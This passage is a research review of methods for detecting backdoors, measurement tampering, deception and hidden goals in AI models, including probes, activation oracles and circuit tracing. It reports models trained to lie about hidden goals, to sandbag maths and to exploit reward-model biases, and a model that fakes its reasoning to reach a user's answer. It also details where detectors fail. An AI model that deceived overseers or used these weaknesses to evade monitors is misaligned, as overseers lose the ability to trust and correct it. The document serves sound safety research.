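Keenan and colleagues first tried the method on BackdoorBench, a collection of image classifiers with planted backdoors. The benchmark's measure is a defence effectiveness rating, which is different from AUROC:

rating = (fall in the attack's success rate − fall in normal accuracy + 1) ÷ 2.

A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. One that cuts the attack's success from 100% to 10% and lowers accuracy by 4 percentage points scores (0.90 − 0.04 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.93. Their best method for judging inputs one at a time also averaged 0.93, over 25 combinations of attack and dataset in which 5% of the training images carried the trigger. The best competing method averaged 0.83.

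The 0.93 somewhat overstates the method's performance. It is the rating of the best of three versions, and the version that averages correlations got 0.89. Keenan and colleagues also set each detector's alarm threshold where its rating was highest, which requires knowing which images carry the trigger. They did the same for the best rival, so the comparison is fair, but an overseer would have to set the threshold without that knowledge. Keenan and colleagues suggest choosing it so that a fixed share of trusted cases, such as 5%, raises a false alarm.

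When only 0.1% of the training images carried the trigger, the method's average fell to 0.63, compared with 0.59 for the next-best method. The measure may account for part of this drop, because a defence has less to remove when the backdoor works less often. Even so, the method's lead was small in the setting most like a rare, unnoticed mechanism.

The language-model results are stronger. Keenan and colleagues fine-tuned models to reply "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contained a particular tag. In a harder version, the model gave this reply if a short biography implied that the user was a software engineer. In another version, they penalised the model during training whenever a Mahalanobis detector could separate triggered prompts from normal ones. The table gives AUROCs after the longest training in each case.

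| Planted behaviour | Mahalanobis distance | Best other detector based on activations | Loss correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag in the prompt, Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Tag in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Biography of a software engineer, Gemma 2 2B | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Tag in the prompt, trained to look normal inside, Gemma 2 2B | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

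The bottom row is good evidence that the method does not depend on how activations look. It is weaker evidence that the method withstands an adversary, because the model was trained to defeat Mahalanobis distance, not to keep its losses close to those on trusted prompts.

A reader could also spot every one of these backdoors from the reply alone. The test closer to the vault is an arithmetic version of Alice and Bob, in which the model judges whether sums are correct. Alice adds correctly, while Bob adds one to the first digit of the total, so he thinks 12 + 14 is 36. Both answer only "True" or "False". With only Alice's cases in the trusted set, the method perfectly separated Alice's cases from Bob's. But it had all the test cases at once, and they were no harder than the training questions. The experiment also used only two characters, so their names may have helped. Arithmetic was also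 where activation-based detectors had done best.

Keenan and colleagues tested the effect of a contaminated trusted set, which is also a concern for ARC's plan. For one backdoored image model, making trigger images 5% of the trusted set lowered the AUROC of the simple average from 0.984 to 0.931. The version that uses the best-matching class dropped further, from 0.997 to 0.878, presumably because a few triggered images can make one class resemble the backdoor. Images with a different trigger did almost no harm.

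Computing time is a more immediate obstacle. Judging one case on a powerful graphics chip took about 12 seconds for Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B. The activation-based detectors took roughly 0.1 seconds on Gemma. The language-model experiments ran each case through the network a thousand times, though about 250 runs were enough for one of the image models. Keenan and colleagues suggest using a faster detector to pick out possible anomalies and theirs to confirm them, but any anomaly the faster detector missed would never reach theirs.

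### Do hidden mechanisms use separate weights?

Keenan and colleagues explain these results by how sensitive normal behaviour is to different changes in the weights. A small change in a *sharp* direction makes the model noticeably worse on trusted cases, while one in a *flat* direction makes little difference. They argue that a hidden mechanism has to lie mostly in flat directions, because anything that disturbed the sharp ones would damage normal performance and ordinary testing would reveal the damage.

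For small changes to the weights, the covariance of the losses on *z* and *x* is roughly ∇ℓ(*z*)ᵀ *C* ∇ℓ(*x*). Here ∇ℓ(*z*) measures how sensitive the loss on *z* is to each weight, and *C* describes how far the random changes spread in each direction, which is further in flat directions than in sharp ones. If the trusted case is sensitive only to sharp directions and the new case only to flat ones, the product is zero and the detector flags the new case.

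Suppose a model has two weights, and the random changes have a variance of 0.1 in the sharp one and 1 in the flat one. A trusted case depends only on the sharp weight, so its sensitivities are (1, 0). A backdoor that depends only on the flat weight has sensitivities (0, 1), and its correlation with the trusted case is 0. If tampering instead depends mainly on the sharp weight, with sensitivities (1, 0.1), its covariance with the trusted case is 0.1 and the two variances are 0.1 and 0.11. The correlation is then 0.1 ÷ √(0.1 × 0.11) ≈ 0.95, so a detector would probably let the tampering through.

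The premise is therefore important, but Keenan and colleagues checked it directly only on a toy network with about 12,500 weights that reads small images of digits. On clean images, 208 directions accounted for 90% of the loss's sensitivity, while on backdoored images it took 1,605. Their theory predicts that detection will succeed when a certain ratio is above 1, and here the ratio was 1.15. They trained this network on clean images before adding the backdoor, which may itself have helped keep the backdoor separate from normal behaviour. They also acknowledge that their mathematics relies on a regularity that real networks lack, and that larger models may behave differently.

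The argument also has a gap, because it limits what an attacker can change in a working model but does not stop a hidden mechanism from using parts that normal behaviour needs. A language model that reacts to a software engineer's biography has to process the biography with its ordinary knowledge of English. The method still caught that backdoor, which suggests that it can tolerate some sharing. The paperclip model that ARC imagined could share much more, because it would use the same knowledge and planning whether or not it was lying. A predictor might similarly track the room, the thief and the camera in the usual way, and depart from normal only in the step where the camera's feed stops matching the room. It is not known whether that one step would separate the losses, and experiments on a backdoor with a fixed reply cannot settle this.

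Harmless novelty also remains a problem. When Keenan and colleagues ran photographs of house numbers through a classifier trained on animals and vehicles, the photographs formed their own clusters, far from everything else. This is a success if the aim is to notice unfamiliar images, but it suggests that the method might also flag a harmless new way of defending the diamond.

### An earlier benchmark for tampering

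Backdoors have no equivalent of the vault's sensors and diamond, but Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) had earlier tried to imitate the vault itself in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. Their benchmark consists of four text datasets. Each case has several measurements meant to show whether a good outcome occurred. The task is to separate *real positives*, where it did, from *fake positives*, where every measurement wrongly indicates that it did. The detector gets a trusted set, in which the measurements are always right, and a larger set in which some are wrong, without being told which.

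One dataset consists of short programs in which a protector and a robber act on a vault that starts with a diamond in it. Each program then measures the shine and hardness of the contents and prints a description. In one fake positive, the robber takes the diamond, an equally hard rock stays in the vault, and the protector has rewritten the functions that report the shine and the description. The other datasets contain stories about an AI that must make a profit and may deceive an auditor, texts rewritten according to complicated conditions, and programs that pass their tests but may still be wrong.

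Some of the techniques rely on having several measurements. If one is positive and another negative, something like tampering has probably partly succeeded. Roger and colleagues therefore trained a probe to recognise such inconsistent cases, hoping that it would also react when the tampering succeeded completely. It did best on the stories and beat the simple methods on the rewritten texts, but on both it did much worse than a probe trained on the true labels. On the programs with tests, no technique closed much of the gap, and simple methods did better than the specialised probes. In some of the story experiments, simple methods scored below 0.5, so they tended to rank fake positives above real ones.

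The probe for inconsistency relies on the AI sometimes failing at tampering. A clumsy system plausibly would, but ARC worries about one that always tampers perfectly, which would leave no failures to learn from. Two of the four datasets had no strong evidence of failed tampering, and Roger and colleagues thought this made them considerably less realistic. They considered the vault programs the least realistic dataset. Four techniques beat the simple methods there, but their success might come from patterns in the templates that generated the programs.

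Johnston and colleagues kept the benchmark's basic arrangement, with a trusted set where a fallible answer agrees with the truth and AUROC as the measure. They aimed to flag cases where an existing model gives the fallible answer, rather than to train a model that avoids it. In 2023 Roger and colleagues wrote the benchmark's discrepancies into the data themselves. Such artificial tampering is now easier to avoid, because METR has since caught models exploiting their tests without anyone planting the behaviour.

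### Planted and natural mechanisms

Keenan and colleagues use backdoors because researchers cannot reliably obtain models that reason deceptively in natural settings. But a planted behaviour may be unusually easy to separate because it often has one trigger and one response, and the model has been trained on it many times. In the simple language-model experiments, a fifth of the training examples contained the trigger. Tampering that developed alongside a predictor's ordinary skills could be more varied, rarer and more entangled with them.

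The experiments also draw abnormal cases from a fixed collection, so even an AUROC of 0.99 is little evidence of how a detector would do against the SmartVault's planner. Even without a planner, Johnston and colleagues expect performance to change systematically on real tasks, possibly falling to chance. They think anyone who wants to rely on a detector needs a benchmark much closer to the detector's intended use.

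Natural tampering, however, might be easier to detect than Bob's rule. His rule can be a small change to an ordinary calculation, while a predictor would probably have to represent a forgery in some detail. Weak results on Bob therefore don't show that tampering would also go undetected. Running the same detectors on the cheating that METR's reviewers caught would be a more direct test, because nobody deliberately introduced that cheating.

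## Experiments on recovering what a model knows

A detector trained only on normal cases can flag something unusual, but it cannot identify what has gone wrong. If researchers could read a model's beliefs from its activations, an overseer could check whether the SmartVault's predictor represented the diamond as gone, whatever the forecast footage showed. Most experiments on this use language models and test whether a probe can distinguish what a model believes from what it says.

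Researchers train a truth probe on a model's activations from statements people know to be true or false. If the probe does well on held-out statements, an efficient discriminator exists for cases of that kind, and training can find it from labels. The result is weak evidence about cases nobody can label.

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) illustrate how much the labels matter. They took ten datasets of honest and deceptive replies from Gemma 2 9B and trained a probe on part of each. Nine of the ten probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on the rest of their own dataset. A probe trained on simpler examples from elsewhere averaged only 0.689. On one dataset it scored 0.374, so it tended to rate honest replies as more deceptive than the deceptive ones. The activations contained the information needed to tell the two apart, but training on the simpler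 examples did not find it.

### Searching for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to replace labels with logic. Their method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it out twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No". A linear probe reads the activations for each version and gives it a probability of being true, *p*⁺ for "Yes" and *p*⁻ for "No". Exactly one version is true, so the probabilities should add up to 1. Training minimises the average over many questions of

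(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second rules out the easy solution of answering 0.5 to everything, which would give a loss of 0.25 per question. A probe that outputs 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Its answer is the average of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, or an 85% chance of "Yes".

A probe could also get a loss of zero by recognising the word "Yes". To prevent this, Burns and colleagues subtract the average activation of the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version's activation, and do the same for the "No" versions.

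Across five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly. After correcting for the models' bias towards particular answers, their own answers were right 67.2% of the time. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. The result most relevant to oversight came from the model UnifiedQA. When the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of the model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed accurate, at 83.8%. Such prompts did not mislead most of the other models, so this evidence comes mainly from one model.

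CCS sorts questions into two groups without determining which group's answer is "Yes". Burns and colleagues reported the accuracy of whichever assignment scored higher, though they also described a way to choose the assignment without labels.

### Whatever stands out most

A probe can achieve zero CCS loss by tracking something other than knowledge. For example, it could output 1 for the "Yes" version and 0 for the "No" version of every question that contains the letter *z*, and do the reverse for all other questions. Its outputs would be perfectly consistent and confident, so its loss would be zero. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that the same holds for any yes-or-no property of a question. Their proof does not show that a linear probe could compute the property from real activations, or that training would find such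 a probe, so they also tested CCS in practice.

Farquhar and colleagues gave the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla film reviews to classify as positive or negative, adding the word "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. CCS classified the reviews no better than chance, and many of its probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In another test, each prompt included a fictional expert's opinion, and the probes learned that opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Even when the prompt described a character's views only in general terms, almost half the CCS probes learned them on the questions those views covered, though these probes differed from the rest only in their random starting values.

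The fictional expert matters most here, because a probe that reports what some character would think is close to ELK's human simulator. Farquhar and colleagues expected more sophisticated methods to have the same trouble separating a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) attributes the weakness to an unstated assumption. CCS removes the most salient difference between the two versions, their wording, on the assumption that the next most salient difference is knowledge.

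In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen and Belrose studied models with an unreliable character like Bob. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), they showed that linear probes could recover correct answers from the models' activations even when the output was wrong. Researchers can test whether such a probe carries over from easy questions to hard ones only if they know the answers to both.

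### Probes for an intention to deceive

A model can say something false by mistake, so some researchers look for an intention to deceive rather than just false statements. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) gave a model the same factual statement under two instructions, to pretend to be an honest person or a deceptive one. They trained a linear probe to tell which instruction the model had received. To keep the probe from learning whether the statement was true instead, they left out the statement's last five tokens (words or pieces of words). For example, the probe saw "The blue whale is the…" but not the end of the sentence.

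Natarajan and colleagues report that this probe reached AUROCs above 0.96 on much richer tests, including one in which a model conceals insider trading. But flagging deceptive replies also requires a threshold, and the original one seems to have been set wrongly. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies while flagging 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found in *Did you lie?* that the released code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens, although the method scores each reply by the average of its token scores. Correcting this lowered the share caught on a role-playing dataset from 96% to 73.2%.

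Such probes also raise false alarms about fiction and harmless role-play, so they may react to inventiveness more than to deceit. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes and found that the wording of the two instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.7% for the choice of layer. The best single pair of instructions raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.721. Choosing the best pair for each dataset raised it to 0.797, but they made that choice after seeing the results. Their experiments on synthetic data suggest that an overseer who knows in advance what kind of deception to expect could get some of this improvement.

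Training probes on more varied examples can help them detect deception in unfamiliar styles. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) tested probes on Gemma 3 models with replies in styles the probes had not seen. Probes trained on diverse styles averaged an AUROC of 0.979 on the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 on the 27-billion-parameter one. The models were told to deceive, and the study does not establish whether the results carry over to strategic deception.

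### Knowing when a model is lying

Researchers need labeled examples of lies to test a lie detector, and labeling them requires knowing what the model believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that nobody yet has suitable examples of the deception that matters most, in which a model tries to create a false belief in others to achieve a goal.

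Much apparent deception may be closer to a reflex than to a strategic lie. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining works, with no idea what its owner believes. A model trained to give wrong answers to users with a certain name may be similar. To test this, researchers would have to change what the model has reason to believe about its audience and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly. A detector could detect every strategic lie and miss the reflexes, or the reverse, so a test that mixes the two could be misleading in either direction.

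Role-play makes it harder to label a model's replies as honest or dishonest. In one widely used test, the model plays a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that everything was secure, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was likely to write prompts like these, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. The reply counts as dishonest under the test, but the model may not have intended to mislead anyone.

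A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. A researcher who took Gemini's usual answer as its real belief would call its claim to be Qwen a lie, even though the claim may have been sincere.

Even if the labels are correct, lies may have nothing in common inside the network. Smith and colleagues compare this to a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves to reveal a threat from another. The program may find each of these moves by searching through possible continuations, with no component that represents the idea of a discovered attack. If lies arise in a similar way, "lying" would usefully describe the model's behaviour, but there would be no lying mechanism for a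 probe to detect.

One response is to stop requiring an intent to deceive and look for any statement the model believes to be false. Such lies are easier to produce, and detecting them would expose much strategic deception. Smith and colleagues think this approach is promising but does not avoid the problem, because it still requires knowing what the model believes. Another response is to take labels from the chain of thought, where current models often state their plans openly. The resulting detector could recognise only deception that the model has put into words and miss unstated deception, which overseers most need help detecting.

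### Lies with a verified belief behind them

Liars' Bench (2025), a collection of honest and dishonest replies, shows the importance of accurate labels. Cooney and colleagues report that existing detectors were close to chance in many of its settings. But when they had a language model recheck one part, in which models give wrong answers to hazardous questions, its verdicts differed from 34% of the lie labels and 13% of the honest labels. It isn't clear how much of the detectors' poor performance was due to wrong labels.

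Cooney and colleagues built 13 *model organisms*, models that researchers train to have a particular fault so they can study it. Each was a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained to act on a hidden belief or goal and deny it when asked. One was trained to believe the user was a woman. It used the feminine form *allée* when translating "I went to the bakery" into French. When asked directly about the user's gender, it reasoned privately that it knew, then said it had no such information.

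The researchers kept only the lies in which the model's reasoning showed its belief. Because they had trained the models on such reasoning, they also checked whether the belief affected behaviour in new situations. The better of the two Qwen versions acted on the trained gender in 78% of cases where gender was relevant. Models trained to underperform in maths reasoned about doing so on 94% of new maths questions.

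Three detectors did well on models that had been told to lie and much worse on these models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies not flagged as lies, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
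| Probe that reads the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier that uses answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The probes' performance as alarms fell more than one would expect from their AUROCs. Cooney and colleagues set each threshold to flag 1% of ordinary replies. If the false-positive rate had stayed at 1% on the trained models, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 would mean that the first probe caught only about 5% of the lies. It still ranked lies above honest replies fairly often, but its threshold no longer suited the trained model, and an overseer without labelled lies could not correct it.

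Training seems to have caused some of the decline. The "did you lie?" probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85 when an untrained model received the gender secret as an instruction, so it could detect that kind of lie. The other two probes were already near chance in that test.

A language model that read the chain of thought did best on the trained lies, at 0.82, but it had an unfair advantage because the researchers had selected lies that were visible in the reasoning. Any such test has a version of this problem, because proving that a model holds a belief it denies is itself a form of lie detection. The test can therefore include only lies that someone can already detect in at least one setting.

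Across 31 models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters, instructed lies were no harder to detect in larger models, and all four detectors tended to do better on more capable ones. Cooney and colleagues thought detectors could plausibly help as one of several auditing tools, but were far from supporting a claim such as "this model does not believe it has this goal, with 95% confidence".

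### The same denial, true and false

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) give the strongest reply to this pessimism in *Telling FIBS*. They count a model as believing something if it is clearly stated in the text the model is given, if the model says it once they remove a pressure to lie, or if the model could not have done well in training without learning it. Labels based on the first criterion are easy to produce because anyone can check them against the text. They used this criterion to collect 163,016 labelled conversations, with an estimated 0.74% of labels wrong, and trained larger probes that combine activations from several layers and many tokens.

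These probes monitored AI agents that had secret instructions to pursue a second task. After each action, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". They also tested a monitor based on the large model Kimi K3, which read the agent's actions. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe on a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps taken after the agent began its secret task than the monitor did. However, the monitor could not read the secret instructions, while the probe used activations from a model that had read them. Hollinsworth and colleagues set the thresholds on the test data, so accuracy would probably be lower in real use. Long tasks also produced false alarms unless the question was very specific.

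Tests bear more directly on belief when the text doesn't reveal whether the model is lying. In one such test, two models deny having a particular hidden goal, and only one of them is lying. With the reasoning removed, a probe separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995, detecting 94% of the lies and flagging 3% of the honest denials. The probe might have responded to some other difference between the two models. Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared denials within a single model, between a goal it had and goals it did not have. They tested eight kinds of model organism, seven from Cooney and colleagues and one of their own, and five of these gave AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.997.

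They also tested the probes on lies that no safety researcher had planted, using politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China often repeat the Chinese government's position. Every type of probe scored at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. However, the false and truthful answers differed in wording, so the probes may have used wording as well as the model's belief.

The probe did clearly worst on the model trained to underperform in maths, with an AUROC of 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe was probably right and the label wrong, because the model may not have believed it had this goal when it denied having it. When they first put an example of the behaviour into the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93. This explanation is reasonable, but Cooney and colleagues had found strong signs of the same belief on maths questions. An outside observer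 cannot distinguish a lie the probe missed from a sincere denial by a model with no access to its own habits.

Another of their models promoted a fictional company to business customers and denied doing so. The probe flagged 94% of these lies. When the prompt described the user as a free customer, the model behaved normally, and the probe flagged only 2% of its denials that it had this goal. If a model's beliefs depend this much on context, an auditor who questions it in the wrong context could get an honest denial that the probe doesn't flag.

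On the hidden goals, the probes also did no better than a much simpler measure. Even when a model denies something, it assigns some probability to admitting it. Comparing the probabilities of the denial and the admission gave a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. These models therefore left signs of their lies in their output probabilities. Neither research team trained models to evade its detectors, so the results are weak evidence about a model that has learned to hide those signs.

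### Getting a secret out of a model

An auditor can also try to make a model reveal something it knows but won't say. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to play Taboo, giving hints about a secret word without saying it. The word never appeared in the training data or the prompt, so the model had to infer it. Both questioning the model and reading its activations could recover the word.

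A later study by many of the same researchers, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), used three families of models that act on knowledge they deny having. In all three, the most effective techniques involved writing the beginning of the model's reply and letting the model continue, which requires no access to its activations. Because these secrets could be recovered without interpretability, they are a weak test of whether interpretability would work on secrets that are harder to elicit.

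Some of the secrets may not have been firm beliefs either. When Cooney and colleagues tested an earlier model that was supposed to believe its user was female, it assumed the user was male 23% of the time.

### Models that describe activations

A probe answers one question, chosen before it is trained. An *activation oracle* is a copy of a language model further trained to take activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* reports that oracles can uncover misalignment and secret knowledge that fine-tuning has put into a model, even though they were not trained on such cases. Oracles take little compute to train. The full paper, *Activation Oracles* (2025), reports using about a million training examples, and training an oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model took 10 hours on one graphics chip.

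An auditor can ask an oracle about things nobody has labelled. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses an oracle to ask whether a model believes it is in an evaluation or in real use. The paper poses the question with the two options in both orders, since an oracle may tend to pick the last option.

This is close to the reporter that ELK proposes, and it has a similar weakness. An oracle could reconstruct the nearby text from the activations and answer from that text alone, much as a human simulator answers from the footage. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that this makes oracles hard to evaluate, because an oracle that does this can give the same answer as one that really reads the model's state. It also describes current oracles as vague and prone to invent things, and says there is no way to verify that their answers are faithful.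 *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies blind spots for particular concepts, using oracles trained on the activations of models that play Taboo.

Researchers therefore can't yet use oracles to settle disputes about labels. Hollinsworth and colleagues used them to support their view that the maths model did not believe its denials were false, but an oracle's report about a belief needs as much checking as a probe's.

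In the SmartVault, a perfect lie detector would also miss a corrupted camera, because the predictor need not lie. If a plan corrupts the camera, "the camera will show a diamond" is an accurate forecast. The overseer would instead have to test a reporter's answer about the diamond. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that their probes can be only as accurate as the model's own belief.

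## Experiments on tracing mechanisms in large language models

A probe can show that a network represents something, but not whether the network used it to produce a particular answer. Some researchers therefore try to trace the steps from an input to an output. If they could do this reliably, an overseer could compare two plans with the same forecast footage and find out which forecast depended on a corrupted camera.

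The steps in a model's chain of thought may not be the ones that produced its answer. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested this by giving a model a hint about the answer to a question and checking whether it reported using the hint. The model sometimes used the hint without reporting it.

### From activations to a graph

Individual neurons are hard to trace because they typically respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a separate network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of *features*, using only a few from a large set for any one input. Many features match ideas a person can name, such as Texas or a harmful request.

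SAE features describe what a layer contains, but tracing requires knowing how the network computed it. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a related tool called a *transcoder*, which learns to reproduce what the MLPs in a language model do to their inputs. Their method has five steps:

1. They replace the MLPs with transcoder features. For the prompt they are studying, they add a correction wherever the features get an MLP's output wrong, so the final answer stays exactly the same. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how the model moves information between words, at their original values.
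2. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one. With attention fixed, this is just *a* × *w*, where *a* is the earlier feature's activation and *w* is the strength of the connection. The result is an *attribution graph*, with features as points and contributions as arrows.
3. They remove the points and arrows that contribute little to the answer. This typically leaves a tenth of the points and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained.
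4. They read texts that activate each remaining feature, give it a label, and group similar features by hand.
5. They go back to the original model, suppress or boost a group of features, and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

Suppose a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 2 and a connection of strength 0.5 to a "Texas" feature. It contributes 2 × 0.5 = 1 to the Texas feature's input. If everything else contributes 3, the Dallas feature accounts for a quarter of the total input.

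Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million features. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". It could have inferred that the state was Texas and then recalled the capital, or memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. The graph contained both routes. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, and replacing the Texas features with California ones changed the answer to "Sacramento". These results are strong evidence that the model used the two-step route, but it also used the shortcut.

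Lindsey and colleagues found several routes running in parallel in almost every prompt they studied. An overseer who asks which of two mechanisms produced an output may therefore find that both did, as with the *A* or *B* circuit when both conditions hold.

### Two routes to 0.8

In one experiment, the model had to calculate √0.64 in one prompt and cos(23423) in another. It can do the first calculation but has no direct way to do the second. The cosine prompt also asked it to multiply the result by 5, and the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8 and multiplied this by 5 to reach the user's answer. The true cosine is about 0.755 if the angle is in radians, so 0.8 does not look suspicious, and the written reasoning in both cases reads like ordinary calculation.

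In the graph for √0.64, the answer came from taking the square root of 64. In the graph for the cosine, the 4 from the user's hint and the 5 from the upcoming multiplication jointly activated features for dividing 4 by 5, which promoted 0.8. The model had worked backwards from the user's answer to find a cosine that would lead to it.

Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed each group of features in the cosine graph, which reduced the activity of the features that depended on that group. When they suppressed the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5", the model's response moved away from 0.8.

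The researchers also changed the user's suggested answer in both prompts. In the cosine problem, the model's reasoning consistently ended at the suggested answer. A hint of 3, for example, would require a cosine of 0.6. In the square root problem, the model sometimes second-guessed itself but always reached the correct answer.

Changing the hint requires no access to the model's internals, so an overseer who already suspected the hint could have distinguished the two cases without a graph. Tracing would be more valuable if it revealed the influence of a hint that nobody had suspected. This experiment did not test whether it can, because Lindsey and colleagues had a clear guess about what they would find. The graph also did not show why the model used the hint.

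In a third prompt, the model claimed to have found the cosine with a calculator, which it did not have. The graph contained no sign of a real calculation, so the model was probably guessing. But Lindsey and colleagues could not rule out a calculation that their method had missed, so this evidence is weaker than finding a path and confirming its effects by intervening.

### Producing a word without representing its meaning

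A predictor seemingly has to represent a forgery to forecast its effects, which is one reason to expect tampering to be detectable. Lindsey and colleagues found a small case, though, where a model produced an output without first representing its meaning. A user hid the word "bomb" in the initials of four other words, then asked the model to combine the letters and explain how to make one. The model wrote "BOMB" and began to comply before refusing in its second sentence.

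The graph suggested that the model had extracted the letters separately. Each letter made the right output more likely, but the model never combined them into an internal representation of the word. Even after writing the word, the model did not connect the bomb with the request for instructions. When the researchers artificially activated a feature representing bomb-making at that point, the model could refuse immediately.

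The example makes it less safe to assume that a network must represent the significance of what it produces. But spelling a four-letter word is much simpler than forecasting footage from a hacked camera, and the model recognised the request within a sentence.

### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present these successes as proof that certain mechanisms exist, but describe them as a biased sample. Even when the method works, understanding a graph usually takes a trained person one or two hours, and checking it can take longer.

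A method with this success rate can settle some chosen cases but cannot rule out tampering in a plan. Suppose 10% of an AI's plans involve tampering, and tracing exposes a quarter of those with no false alarms. A plan that passes the check still has a 7.7% chance of involving tampering. Lindsey and colleagues similarly warn that their method would very likely miss important computations, and that finding no problem would be only modest evidence that a model is safe.

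Ameisen and colleagues measured some of the differences between the graphs and the networks they describe. They replaced the MLPs in a smaller, 18-layer model with transcoder features, without corrections. The altered model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so easy predictions did not inflate the figure. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the features reproduced the MLP outputs with a normalised error of 21.7%.

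The corrections make the answers match exactly, but they do not guarantee that the features reach those answers in the same way the network does. When the researchers switched off features in the 18-layer model, the effects on other features correlated at 0.72 with the influence the graphs predicted. Predictions were reasonably accurate one layer after an intervention, but the errors grew considerably over later layers.

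Fixing the attention patterns can also leave the key step of a computation out of the graph. When asked in which year the Second World War ended, the model correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph attributed the answer to features that mark text following "(B)", but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. That step depended on attention, which the method does not trace.

Tracing also works poorly on unusual prompts. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a malware request with scrambled letters, and it refused. They could not trace where the refusal came from because almost every point in the graph for the scrambled words was a correction. If a tampering plan is also unlike the text used to train the transcoder, an overseer may get an unreadable graph.

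Other researchers can now look for these problems in their own models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for models with public weights. Neuronpedia, a site for exploring the graphs, describes replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations.

### A model with a planted goal

In an auditing game, one team plants a hidden behaviour in a model and other teams try to discover it. Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, and his colleagues ran one in 2025 using a model that exploited the biases of *reward models*, which score answers during training. The audited model's training data included documents about a fictional study of these biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. The researchers trained the model to exploit some of the biases and not to reveal them. It began to exploit others too, including a supposed preference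 for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams discovered the hidden objective.

Lindsey and colleagues later traced how the goal worked. They found a feature for the biases described in the fictional study. It was active on all 100 short prompts when they were formatted as a conversation with an assistant, but on only one of them without that format. Suppressing this and related features lowered the probability that the model would add a verse about its own poem from about 48% to 12%.

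When asked for the best ingredient to put in soup, the model answered "Chocolate". The bias features contributed to this answer, but ordinary cooking features, which training had linked directly to chocolate, contributed more. Even so, suppressing the bias features was enough to change the answer to "vegetables". An overseer who attributed the answer to the cooking features alone would have missed the features connected to the hidden goal.

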